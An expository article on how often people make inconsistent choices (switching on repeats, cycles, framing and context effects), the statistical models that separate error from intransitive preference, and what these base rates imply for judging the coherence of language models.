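# How often people choose inconsistently, and what that says about the coherence of AI systems

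## Kinds of choice inconsistency and how each is counted

Choice inconsistency is a conflict among a chooser's own choices. For example, someone picks the soup over the salad and an hour later, with nothing changed, picks the salad over the soup. An observer can see the conflict without knowing which dish is better, which is much of the appeal of consistency as a standard. Because tastes are subjective, most theorists judge a chooser's rationality by whether the choices fit together, as Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers explain in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (2006). Experimenters have been counting people's inconsistent choices since at least 1951, and more recently they have begun to run similar tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

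People use these tests to support claims that an AI system is incoherent, that it is more coherent than people, or even that smarter systems are less coherent than simpler ones. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six language models for dollar valuations of flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single set of values could reproduce the answers. That finding covers only models, and judging whether they did badly also requires knowing how consistent people are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models on moral choices and deliberately did not compare them with people. They consider it unsettled whether wording and order affect models more than they affect people.

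What the comparison needs is a base rate: how often a given inconsistency occurs in a stated population and task.

### Options, lotteries and preferences

An option is anything a chooser can pick, and a menu is the set of options on offer. A choice from a menu of two is a binary choice. In many experiments the options are lotteries (or gambles), which are lists of possible outcomes, each with a probability. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) used lotteries built from four outcomes, a loss of £1 and gains of £1, £3 and £5, with probabilities in eighths. Each participant saw 50 pairs of lotteries four times. Afterwards a computer picked one of the participant's 200 choices at random, played out the chosen lottery, and added the result to the participant's pay. Any of the choices could be the one picked,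 so participants had a reason to take all of them seriously. Economists call this an incentivized choice.

A preference is a comparative evaluation of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006). Indifference means that the agent values the two equally. Experimenters infer preferences from choices, and the inference can go wrong. Most of the experiments force a choice, so an indifferent participant has to pick something and may pick something else next time without having changed her mind. Rieskamp and colleagues give this warning about one of the best-known studies of repeated choice. A participant may also have no ranking to report. In the encyclopedia's example, few people could say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, and a forced answer is close to a guess.

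### The five inconsistencies and the requirements they break

Choosing the soup once and the salad the next time from the same menu is an example of switching on a repeat. It violates perfect consistency across occasions, the strictest requirement on Rieskamp and colleagues' list. Experimenters count switches by repeating a choice, usually with other choices in between, and comparing the answers. Spicer and colleagues presented each pair of lotteries four times, which gives six comparisons per pair. The switching rate is the share of comparisons in which the two answers differ.

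A cycle needs at least three options. Suppose a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She chooses box 1 over box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other balls look about the same. She chooses box 2 over box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 over box 1 for its blue one. Each choice is sensible on its own, but no ranking of the boxes fits all three choices. Together they violate transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The standard worry about cycles is that they cost money. If a stamp collector has cyclic preferences among three stamps and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better, she can make three swaps and end up with her original stamp and 30 cents less.

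Choices can appear to form a cycle when they are pooled, even if each one follows a consistent ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, describes a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two of three places. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the place nearer to her classroom. Over many weeks, she picks the alumni center over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times in three. The student suspects that she is irrational, but each choice follows that day's ranking by distance, and the cycle appears only when he adds up the days.

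A preference reversal occurs when two ways of asking for a person's preference give opposite answers. For example, a person choosing between two raffle tickets may take the one with a good chance of a small prize over the one with a small chance of a big prize, but name a higher price for the second when asked to price each. This violates procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent methods of asking should reveal the same preference. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) concluded that the failure of procedure invariance was the main cause of these reversals and that intransitivity could not adequately explain them.

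In a framing effect, people choose differently when the wording of a problem changes but the method of asking stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* discusses a lung-cancer study in which surgery was described either as 90 of 100 people living through the operation or as 10 of 100 dying during it or soon after. The statistics are identical, but respondents favored the alternative, radiation therapy, more often when the figures were given as deaths. This violates invariance (or description invariance), the requirement that different descriptions of the same problem lead to the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman consider invariance essential but transitivity open to question, for instance because regret depends on what one turned down. In their view, then, a framing effect is a more serious failing than a cycle, so a verdict of "incoherent"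 should name the requirement that failed.

Context effects are changes in people's choices caused by which other options are available. Rieskamp and colleagues give the example of a buyer torn between a 6-pound laptop with a 15-inch display and a 3-pound laptop with a 13-inch display. The shop then adds a 3.5-pound laptop with a 13-inch display. The new laptop is plainly worse than the 3-pound one, but its presence makes buyers more likely to pick the 3-pound one. This violates regularity, the requirement that adding an option never raises the chance of choosing one that was already there.

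A second requirement on menus, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the relative preference between two options does not depend on what else is on offer. Buyers violate it when they are roughly indifferent between any two of three cameras but, shown all three, favor the one in the middle on quality and price. Some violations look reasonable. If a commuter chooses between a car and a blue bus and a red bus is added, she may split her bus trips between the two buses and drive as often as before. She can then start choosing the car more often than the blue bus, although neither has changed.

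| Inconsistency | Requirement it breaks | What the experimenter compares | Usual denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on a repeat | Perfect consistency across occasions | Two answers to one choice | Repeated choices |
| Cycle | Transitivity | Three binary choices among three options | Triples of options |
| Preference reversal | Procedure invariance | One choice and two prices | Pairs of options |
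| Framing effect | Description invariance | Answers under two wordings | People who saw each wording |
| Context effect | Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or regularity | Answers from a smaller and a larger menu | People who saw each menu |

A chooser can score high on one of these rates and low on another. One who always takes A over B, B over C and C over A has a switching rate of zero and a cycle rate (the share of tested triples on which choices form a cycle) of 100%. One who flips a coin every time has a switching rate of 50% but a cycle rate of 25%, because two of the eight possible answer patterns on a triple are cycles. There is no obvious way to combine these rates into a single coherence score.

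### Why a rate needs a denominator

Suppose that 8% of triples are cyclic and that each person faces ten independent triples. The chance of completing all ten without a cycle is 0.92^10, or about 43%, so about 57% of people show at least one cycle. The same data could therefore be summarized as showing that cycles are rare, at 8% of triples, or that most people choose in a cycle at least once.

The 57% also depends on how the cycles are spread across people. If a few people produced all of them, cycling on every triple they faced, only 8% of people would show a cycle. If nobody produced more than one, 80% would. The figure also rises with the length of the test. With 50 independent triples instead of ten, over 98% of people would show a cycle, even if they were just as consistent as before. This matters for AI systems because an experimenter can give a language model thousands of triples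 in an afternoon and is then almost certain to find a cycle.

Published figures differ in this way. Rieskamp and colleagues cite one early study in which 7% to 14% of triples violated transitivity, and another in which eight of 38 business managers (21%) showed some intransitivity. If each manager had faced ten independent triples, a cycle rate of about 2.3% per triple would have been enough to produce that 21%. The gap can be wider still for switching. In a 2001 experiment by the economist John Hey, participants changed 11% of their choices on average between the first and second sessions, and all 53 changed at least one.

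Wasson and colleagues' results need the same care. They sorted the models' answers into 60 sets, each covering all the pairs among seven moral principles, and 24 of the 60 (40%) failed the most lenient test of transitivity. Each set contains 35 triples, and a single failing triple makes the whole set fail. If the triples were independent, a failure rate of about 1.5% per triple would make 40% of the sets fail. This is only a rough guide to the scale, because each pair of principles belongs to several triples and so the triples are not independent.

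Shared pairs can also distort a plain count of cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone choosing between pairs of 102 shapes, numbered 0 to 101, who picks the higher number in every pair but one. The choices contain one cycle if the exception is picking shape 0 over shape 2, but 100 cycles if it is picking shape 0 over shape 101. Either way, only one of the 5,151 choices breaks the ranking.

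Some triples cannot form a cycle once two of the choices are made. For example, if B beats both A and C, no choice between A and C can create one. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, labels such triples "not testable" and reports violation rates of 4.7% to 15.3% for three language models, all since superseded, that judged the answers. When choices are made by coin flip, half of all triples are untestable, and leaving them out of the denominator doubles the cycle rate from 25% to 50%.

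Framing and context effects raise a different problem. Experimenters often show each version of a question to a different group, so the results reveal little beyond the minimum share of people who would answer differently if they saw both. Suppose 40% of one group choose surgery under one wording and 60% of another group choose it under the other. If every change were towards surgery, 20% of people would answer differently. If the 40% all moved away from surgery and the other 60% all moved towards it, everybody would.

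### How an experimenter asks a language model to choose

Wasson and colleagues' prompt, the text that the model receives and continues, contained two one-sentence situations, numbered 1 and 2, and an instruction to answer with only the number of the morally worse one. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step then draws one token according to those probabilities. If "1" has a probability of 70% and "2" has 30%, the model will answer "1" to the same prompt about seven times in ten.

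The sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the draw follows the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favor the likelier token, and at 0 it is always chosen. A temperature of T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T, so odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9 at 0.5. With those starting odds, two independent draws disagree 42% of the time at a temperature of 1, 26% at 0.5, and never at 0. Because the same model can produce such different rates, a language model's switching rate means very little unless the temperature is also reported.

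Wasson and colleagues read the two probabilities directly instead of drawing an answer. With a person, researchers can only estimate choice probabilities from repeated answers. But the method captures the model's answer before it has written out any reasoning, which might have changed it. The method also works only where the developer exposes the probabilities, which ruled out Anthropic's Claude.

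A model's answer can also depend on an option's position and label. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the positions of the two situations, the resulting ranking of moral principles, or the set of triples that broke transitivity, changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. To allow for such effects, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, presented each pair of items in both orders, under four wordings and with random labels, and sampled repeatedly in each condition. They report that models often refuse to choose, especially in hard ethical cases. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), an experiment with lotteries, codes an answer that shows no preference as halfway between the two options. Dropping such answers instead would give a different rate of inconsistency from the same transcripts.

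Experimenters usually put each question, or each run of questions, to a model in a fresh session, a new conversation that carries nothing over from earlier ones. A person who meets a choice again may remember her first answer and stick to it, but a model in a fresh session can't. It is also unclear whether a fresh session should count as a new chooser. Chawla and colleagues treat repeated samples as one chooser answering again, while *Mimicry without understanding* counts 400 separate sessions with two models as 400 agents, much like 400 participants. "Per person" is the easiest denominator to understand in human studies, but to use it for a language model, the experimenter must first decide what counts as a person.

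## How often people change their answer to a repeated choice

In most tests of switching, researchers don't tell participants that they will see a pair of lotteries again. Participants typically don't learn how their earlier gambles turned out before the pair is repeated, so they have no new information to act on. Many still change their answers. Mosteller and Nogee observed this in 1951, and Spicer and colleagues list many later experiments with repeated choices, including Camerer (1989), Starmer and Sugden (1989), Hey and Orme (1994), and Ballinger and Wilcox (1997). Experiments of this kind rarely showed a pair more than twice.

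### From choice probabilities to switching rates

Suppose a chooser picks lottery A over lottery B with probability p each time the pair appears, independently of her other answers. She picks A and then B with probability p(1−p), and B and then A with the same probability. Her switching rate is therefore 2p(1−p).

Someone who picks A over B with probability p = 0.5 changes her answer on 50% of repeats. At p = 0.85 the rate is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 25.5%, and at p = 0.99 it is about 2%. A person who picks A 85% of the time has a fairly clear preference, but she still changes her answer on about one repeat in four, because the rare choice of B can come either first or second. The same formula gives the 42% switching rate of a language model whose two answers have probabilities of 70% and 30%.

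Solving for p gives (1 + √(1−2s))/2, where s is the switching rate, so someone who switches 20% of the time picks their favorite about 89% of the time. This works only if p is the same for every pair. An average switching rate of about 25% could come from someone who picks their favorite 85% of the time on every pair, or from someone who flips a coin on half the pairs and never changes their answer on the other half.

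Independent answers also can't produce a switching rate above 50%, however random they are. A person who remembers her first answer and deliberately gives the other one next time has a rate of 100%.

### The measured rates

In an experiment by John Hey, 53 participants chose between the same 100 pairs of lotteries in each of five sessions, held at least two days apart (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025, *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*). Spicer and colleagues report that participants gave the same answer from one session to the next 89.8% of the time, so they switched about 10% of the time.

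Spicer and colleagues' own rates were about twice as high. The switching rate was 19.3% in their first experiment, the one with prizes of up to £5. In their second, 28 people saw a more varied set of lotteries 12 times over three days within one week, and the rate was 24.0%. They also cite an experiment by Glöckner and Pachur that used some of the same lotteries, in which the rate was 21% on a single repeat.

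Dohmen and Gerasimou tested 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn on 15 menus of lotteries, nine of them pairs, and showed each menu five times. For each pair, they report how many people chose one lottery in the first round and the other in the last. Adding up the nine pairs gives 494 changes in 2,772 comparisons, or about 18%. The true rate is slightly higher, because participants could decline to choose at a small expected cost, and refusals don't count as changes.

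Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students in Los Angeles ten questions about lotteries, each several times. They report the share of people who didn't give the same answer on all three plain repetitions of a question. With only two options, two of the three pairs of answers from such a person must differ (in A, A, B, only the first two match), so the switching rate is two-thirds of the published share. On the four questions they classed as hard, an average of 46% of people gave mixed answers, which makes the switching rate about 31%. In a second treatment, they announced that each question would come three times in a row, and the rate on the hard questions was still about 27%.

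| Experiment | People | Pairs | Times shown | Gap between the answers compared | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey | 53 | 100 | 5 | At least two days | 10% |
| Spicer and colleagues, first | 155 | 47 | 4 | Within one session | 19% |
| Spicer and colleagues, second | 28 | 72 | 12 | From minutes to days | 24% |
| Dohmen and Gerasimou | 308 | 9 | 5 | First to last round of one session | 18% |
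| Agranov and Ortoleva, hard questions, unannounced | 80 | 4 | 3 | Other questions in between | 31% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva, hard questions, announced | 80 | 4 | 3 | None | 27% |

Dohmen and Gerasimou, Agranov and Ortoleva, and Spicer and colleagues all paid out one randomly drawn choice, so money was at stake in these choices. The largest prize was 24 pounds or euros in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment and $10 in Agranov and Ortoleva's main experiment.

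### Obvious choices and hard ones

People switch least when a question has an obvious answer. In one of Dohmen and Gerasimou's pairs, both lotteries gave a 50% chance of winning 10, but the first gave a 35% chance of winning 20 and the second only 30%. The first lottery dominates the second, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Only two of the 308 participants switched between the first and last rounds. Fifteen switched on the other pair with a dominated lottery, perhaps because it was the first question asked. On each of the remaining seven pairs, between 38 and 93 people switched, or 12% to 30%. The highest figure came from two lotteries with the same average payout and awkward probabilities such as 22.5% and 17.5%.

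The average depends heavily on the mix of questions. When Agranov and Ortoleva repeated questions without announcing it, the switching rate was 31% on the four hard questions but 13% across all ten, because hardly anyone switched on the other six, which were either easy or had a dominated option. Spicer and colleagues left dominated pairs out of their rates, which raises the rates. They also excluded participants who chose too many dominated lotteries, which probably lowers them.

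People might find a choice harder, and so change their answer more often, when the two lotteries are close in expected value, the average payout weighted by probability. In Spicer and colleagues' first experiment, each additional pound of difference raised the odds of a repeated answer by about 22%. The evidence from their second experiment was mixed. A conventional test detected a small effect, but a Bayesian analysis favored no effect.

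Two of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions help explain why closeness in value is such a weak guide to switching. One offered 98 tokens for certain or 103 tokens for certain (20 tokens were worth a dollar). The options differ by only five tokens, and nobody switched. Another offered either an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens, or a lottery that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56 with equal probability. These differ by 5.5 tokens in expected value, and 45% of people gave inconsistent answers. The second question seems to be hard because people have to weigh the chance of a big win against a safer payoff. Earlier experimenters, including Mosteller and Nogee, found more switching between options of similar value, but Agranov and Ortoleva argue that hard questions also tend to be close ones, so those experiments couldn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of closeness.

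### Order, distance and practice

Experimenters usually shuffle the questions between repeats, and this could cause some of the measured switching. For example, a middling lottery might look attractive after a run of poor ones and dull after a run of good ones. Spicer and colleagues tested this by showing participants some rounds in the same order and others in a different order. The order made no difference to how often participants repeated an answer. In the first experiment, rounds with matching orders were always two rounds apart, which could have hidden an effect, but there was still no effect when the second experiment varied the distance. Since participants also got no feedback on their winnings, most of the switching probably comes from the participants themselves.

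In the first experiment, each extra round between two answers lowered the odds that they agreed by about 16%. In the second experiment, whether the two answers fell on the same day made no detectable difference after accounting for the number of rounds between them.

This explains a small part of a discrepancy in the table. Spicer and colleagues adapted the lotteries in their first experiment from Hey's, yet found nearly twice as much switching. Hey compared only neighboring sessions, which favors agreement. But by Spicer and colleagues' estimate of the distance effect, comparing only neighboring rounds would raise their agreement rate from 80.7% to about 82%, well short of Hey's 89.8%. Most of the difference is unexplained, which is a reason not to treat any one of these rates as the general human rate.

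People also become more consistent with practice. In Spicer and colleagues' first experiment, nearly all of the gain came after the first round, while in the second it continued over the 12 rounds. But participants' choices didn't get better by the usual standards. In the first experiment, they chose the lottery with the higher expected value slightly less often over time, and more often chose the one with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. They also answered faster. They seem to have settled on a simple, cautious rule, although Spicer and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could have had the same effect.

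Dohmen and Gerasimou, like Spicer and colleagues, found that practice makes people more consistent. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's first round, 34% of participants made 15 choices that all fitted a single ranking without ties, and by the fifth round 57.5% did. The two teams disagree about whether practice also makes people choose better. The share of participants who chose a dominated lottery at least once fell from 7% to 3% in Dohmen and Gerasimou's study, but such choices became more common over time in Spicer and colleagues' second experiment.

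When a participant's first and last answers to a pair differed, Dohmen and Gerasimou also showed the pair again, without saying which answer had come first, and asked which lottery the participant now preferred. About 71% of the answers matched the last-round choice and about a quarter matched the first-round one. If each choice had been an independent draw with a fixed probability, the two shares should have been about equal, because people who switched would be as likely to go from A to B as from B to A. Some participants seem to have worked out what they wanted along the way, though others may have just remembered their more recent answer.

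A language model that answers each question in a fresh session gets no practice from earlier questions, so people's early rounds are a better comparison than their later ones.

### How well anyone could predict these choices

If people contradict their own earlier answers on a fifth of repeats, that should limit how accurately a theory can predict their choices. In *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior* (2020), Sifar and Srivastava measured how consistently people chose between gambles that were either described to them or learned from experience. For gambles learned from experience, the best available models matched people's choices about as well as people matched their own earlier choices. For described gambles, the models matched people's choices significantly better than people did. Sifar and Srivastava find this precision suspicious because they consider human preferences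 irreducibly noisy.

However, a model can legitimately match a person's choices more often than she matches her own. The chooser with p = 0.85 gives the same answer twice 74.5% of the time, but a model that always predicts her favorite is right 85% of the time, because only her answer is noisy, whereas comparing two of her answers involves noise in both. A switching rate of 20% therefore allows up to 89% accuracy on single choices if p is the same for every pair, and less if it varies. The model in this example is also more consistent than the person, since it never switches.

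Averaging over people further raises the ceiling on how accurate a model can be. If 1,000 people each choose lottery A 70% of the time, about 420 of them will switch when the choice is repeated, but the share choosing A will be close to 70% both times. A model that predicts 70% will therefore match the share almost exactly.

Sifar and Srivastava (2022) returned to this problem in *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, and called it a paradox of excess predictability. Earlier research implied that no model's squared prediction error should be more than about 5% lower than that of cumulative prospect theory, a leading psychological theory of risky choice. The best predictive models cut it by nearly 50%. Sifar and Srivastava note that the two figures don't directly conflict, because the 5% limit came from people's judgments of what guaranteed sum a gamble was worth, while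 the models predicted choices between two options, averaged across people. So they ran a new test with repeated choices.

### Switching on purpose

People may switch because their tastes drift or because they misjudge an option. Agranov and Ortoleva used announced repetitions to test whether people also switch deliberately. A person whose tastes change with her mood might answer differently ten minutes later, but her mood is unlikely to change between two consecutive screens. A person who has misjudged a lottery has no reason to judge it afresh a few seconds later, so she should repeat her mistake. If people switch even when they know they are answering the same question three times in a row, the obvious remaining explanation is that they are switching deliberately.

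When questions were repeated far apart and without warning, 90% of participants gave inconsistent answers to at least one question. The share was 71% when participants were told about the repetitions. Agranov and Ortoleva classified 61% of participants as switching under both conditions but never on a question with a dominated option, and 23% as switching only when the repetitions were far apart. Another 6% never switched.

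The fall from 90% to 71% in the share of people who switched at least once exaggerates the effect of the announcement, since the switching rate on hard questions fell only from 31% to 27%. The share of people fell further because the switching was concentrated among fewer of them. If inconsistent answers had been spread randomly across participants, about 88% would have answered at least one announced hard question inconsistently, but only 70% did. This concentration is consistent with some people having a policy of varying their answers and others not having one.

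Response times support the same reading. When participants had been told that a hard question would be repeated, they took a median of seven seconds to answer it the first time and two seconds the second and third times. Two seconds was roughly how long it took to move the mouse and click, and participants were just as quick when repeating a choice with a dominated option. They evidently weren't reconsidering the lotteries, but many still changed their answers.

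In one of the four unannounced appearances of each question, Agranov and Ortoleva also let participants have the computer toss a coin to decide between the lotteries, at a cost of one token (five cents) from their winnings. Someone who is merely indifferent has no reason to pay for this, because she could pick either lottery for free. Still, 29% of participants chose the coin at least once. Most of them did so on hard questions, but 8% did so on an easy question and 4% on a question with a dominated option, where tossing a coin makes little sense, so a few of the tosses were probably due to confusion or curiosity.

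At the end of the experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked participants why they had changed their answers to the announced questions, and two assistants who didn't know the purpose of the research sorted the replies. Of the 52 switchers whose replies both assistants classified the same way, 41 (79%) said they had switched deliberately. Six had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and nobody called it a mistake. Around 70% of those who switched deliberately mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the options. One participant wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try."

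Diversifying is odd here, because only one randomly drawn choice counts for payment. Someone who chooses A twice and B once gets a two-in-three chance of A and a one-in-three chance of B, not a portfolio of both. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of risky choice, this mixture can't be worth more than the better option. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 9, the mixture is worth about 9.7.

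Agranov and Ortoleva's preferred explanation is a model of cautious choice. A person has several ways of valuing money and judges each lottery by whichever gives the lowest figure. Suppose that lottery A is worth $3 on one valuation and $1 on another, and that for B it is the other way round. Each lottery on its own then counts as $1, but an even mixture might be worth about $2 on both valuations, so she prefers to mix. The model also predicts that people who switch will tend to violate expected utility theory in other ways. Agranov and Ortoleva found this, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.2. (Whether such caution is reasonable is a question about rationality in general, not about switching rates.)

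The pattern also appeared with larger stakes and in choices that didn't involve lotteries. When Agranov and Ortoleva gave 26 Caltech students a single announced question with prizes of up to $45, half varied their answers. In two more experiments, 34% of participants varied between payment schedules with different amounts today and in two weeks, and 42% varied between an equal and an unequal division of money among three people. Agranov and Ortoleva also cite a study of German university admissions, where applicants submit several rankings of universities at the same time and only one counts. In that study, Dwenger and colleagues found that a significant fraction of applicants submit rankings that contradict each other, even when they have no strategic reason to.

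The argument from announced repetitions is open to doubt because it assumes that tastes stay the same from one question to the next, and Agranov and Ortoleva concede that their data can't rule out tastes that change with every question. Participants explained their choices only afterwards, when asked for a reason, and may have made one up. Being told that the same question is coming three times may also suggest to participants that they are expected to vary their answers.

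Indifference could also explain why people switch. Dohmen and Gerasimou, who take this explanation more seriously than Agranov and Ortoleva did, treated lotteries as tied if a participant chose different ones from the same menu on different occasions. They then checked whether one ranking with ties could account for all 75 of the participant's choices. It could for 26% of participants, and more than half of these had at least one tie, so their switching may not have been inconsistent. Indifference alone doesn't explain every choice made by the other 74%. The method also makes indifference easy to find, because it counts any switch as a tie. Dohmen and Gerasimou quote a 1959 warning from Davidson and Marschak that interpreting inconsistency in this way would probably make indifference "all-pervasive."

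Practice effects are also hard to explain if most switching is deliberate. People became more consistent as the experiment went on in both Spicer and colleagues' and Dohmen and Gerasimou's studies, and a wish to diversify gives them no obvious reason to do so. Agranov and Ortoleva reject the idea that their participants were still discovering their preferences, because 71% of them switched in a late part of the experiment. But that part also included the announcements, which could have encouraged switching while practice was reducing it. Deliberate variation probably accounts for some of the 10% to 31% in the table, but these experiments can't establish how much, because none of them measured the effects of practice and announcements separately.

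## Models that separate random error from inconsistent preference

If people change their answers on 10% to 31% of repeated choices, some of their choices will form cycles by accident, even if everyone has a consistent ranking. Before interpreting a count of cycles, an experimenter has to work out how many to expect from error alone. That number depends on how the errors arise, which researchers have modeled in four main ways.

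### Constant error

In the simplest model, a person has one ranking and picks the lower-ranked option with the same probability, e, on every pair. Conlisk used a version of this model in 1989, and Harless and Camerer used another in 1994. Economists call the error a tremble, which suggests a slip of the hand, but misreading a lottery could also cause it.

Suppose someone ranks A above B above C and errs independently on each pair. Her choices can form a cycle in two ways. She can get A–B and B–C right and A–C wrong, which has probability (1−e)²e. Or she can get A–B and B–C wrong and A–C right, which produces the opposite cycle and has probability e²(1−e). Her cycle rate is the sum:

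(1−e)²e + e²(1−e) = e(1−e)[(1−e) + e] = e(1−e)

Her switching rate is 2e(1−e), by the usual formula for repeated choices, which is twice her cycle rate. With e = 0.15, she switches on 25.5% of repeats and cycles on 12.75% of triples, even though her preferences are transitive. With e = 0.5, she switches on 50% of repeats and cycles on 25% of triples, the same rates as the coin flipper.

By this rule, the switching rates of 10% to 31% that experimenters have measured with lotteries would produce cycles on 5% to 15.5% of triples. Finding cycles on 10% of triples is therefore weak evidence of intransitive preferences. The excess cycle rate is better evidence. It is the observed cycle rate minus the rate that random error alone would produce in a chooser with one transitive ranking.

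The model ignores how hard a choice is. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, call it inadequate in most circumstances for this reason. People switch far more on hard questions than on easy ones, so any single value of e would be too low for the hard questions and too high for the easy ones.

### Noise on the values

Psychologists have long studied errors of perception, which are more common when two things are nearly equal. If someone lifts a 100-gram gold coin and a 105-gram one, there is about a 20% chance that she will judge the lighter coin to be the heavier, according to Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. Random utility models treat preference in the same way. Each option has a value V, the chooser's mind adds some noise ε at each choice, and she picks the option with the higher total:

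P(A over B) = P(V(A) + ε(A) > V(B) + ε(B))

In the basic Fechner model, the noise averages zero and is independent across options. Thurstone's best-known version, from 1927, uses normally distributed noise with the same spread for every option. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead, which makes the arithmetic easy because the odds of picking A over C equal the odds of picking A over B times the odds of picking B over C. If someone picks A over B with odds of 17 to 3 (85%) and B over C with the same odds, they pick A over C with odds of 289 to 9 (97%).

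When asked again, this chooser switches 25.5% of the time on A–B and B–C but only 6% of the time on A–C, for an average of 19%. Halving that average gives an estimated cycle rate of 9.5% of triples. Her actual rate is 4.4%, because the easiest way to produce a cycle is to get only A–C wrong, and she errs least often on that pair. Halving the switching rate can therefore overstate how many cycles are due to error and hide some that reflect inconsistent preferences.

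Regenwetter and colleagues point out that models with normally distributed noise also imply weak stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. For decades it was the standard test of transitivity in people whose answers vary.

The basic Fechner model predicts far more choices of dominated lotteries than people make. The two lotteries in one of Dohmen and Gerasimou's dominated pairs were close in value, so noise large enough to explain the switching on other pairs should have caused frequent switching on this one too, but hardly anyone switched. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) illustrates the problem with a traveler who is indifferent between a trip to Rome and a trip to Paris. She always chooses Rome plus $1 over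 Rome alone. If her choices depended only on the difference in value, she would also always choose Rome plus $1 over Paris, but an extra dollar doesn't settle that choice.

How noisy a person's choices are seems to depend on how easily they can compare the two options. Butler and colleagues tested this with 138 people. They took a fairly safe bet (a 90% chance of £10 for some participants and 65% for others) and a riskier one (a 25% chance of £40), and paired each with a series of increasingly attractive alternatives. People switch away from the bet as the alternative improves, and they switch more gradually if the bet's value is noisy. In the basic Fechner model the noise belongs to the bet, so the kind of alternative shouldn't change which bet looks noisier. But the safer bet looked less noisy than the riskier one when the alternatives were guaranteed sums, and noisier when they were small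 chances of winning £60. Some later versions of the model, in which the noise depends on the pair of options, can accommodate this result.

### A different ranking at each choice

Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a mixture model, in which people make no errors at all. At each choice, the chooser draws one of several transitive rankings and follows it. The probability of choosing A over B is the total probability of the rankings that put A first:

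P(A over B) = sum of the probabilities of all rankings with A above B

The adviser with a different classroom each day fits this model. She has three rankings, each with a probability of one-third. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity because she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

The model has its own test, called the triangle inequality. Any ranking with A above B and B above C must have A above C. If the first holds 90% of the time and the second holds 90% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time, so the chooser must pick A over C at least that often. In general:

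P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser just passes the test, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with another student's adviser, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His choices look more sensible and satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings could produce them, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1.

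When a choice is repeated, a chooser who draws a new ranking each time switches at the usual rate of 2p(1−p), which is 44% for the first adviser. Her cycle rate depends on how long she keeps each ranking. If she uses one ranking for all three choices, she never cycles. If she draws a new one for each choice, she cycles in one direction with probability (2/3)³ and in the other with probability (1/3)³, for a total of one third of triples. This is more than the 25% expected from coin flips, so even a cycle rate above 25% does not prove that preferences are intransitive.

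The mixture model doesn't allow for mistakes. Some people occasionally choose a dominated lottery, and the model has to treat each such choice as a real preference for less money. The second adviser might also have made mistakes. In one of Birnbaum's examples, someone who always ranks A above B above C produces exactly the adviser's percentages by erring 10% of the time on A–B and B–C and 30% of the time on A–C. A violation of the triangle inequality therefore rules out a mixture of error-free rankings, but not transitive preferences with errors.

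Regenwetter and colleagues reasonably object to error models too, because people often split their answers to a pair nearly evenly, and attributing this to an error rate close to 50% explains very little.

### Estimating error from two repetitions

The true-and-error model allows for both errors and differences in preference. It grew out of a 1971 paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic on preference reversals, and Birnbaum has since developed it in a long series of papers. The idea is to ask each question twice in a short session, with other questions in between. The model assumes that a person's true preference stays the same during the session, so any switch must be an error. Let p be the share of people who truly prefer A, and e the error rate for that question. Then:

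- share choosing A both times = p(1−e)² + (1−p)e²
- share switching = 2e(1−e)
- share choosing A on any one occasion = p(1−e) + (1−p)e

Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, works through an example in which 100 people choose between A and B twice. Sixty-five choose A both times, 15 choose B both times, 10 switch from A to B and 10 switch from B to A. The switching rate is 20%, so 2e(1−e) = 0.20, where e is the probability of an error on each choice. This gives e = 0.113. On each occasion 75% chose A, so 0.75 = 0.887p + 0.113(1−p), where p is the share of people who truly prefer A. This gives p = 0.823, or about 82%.

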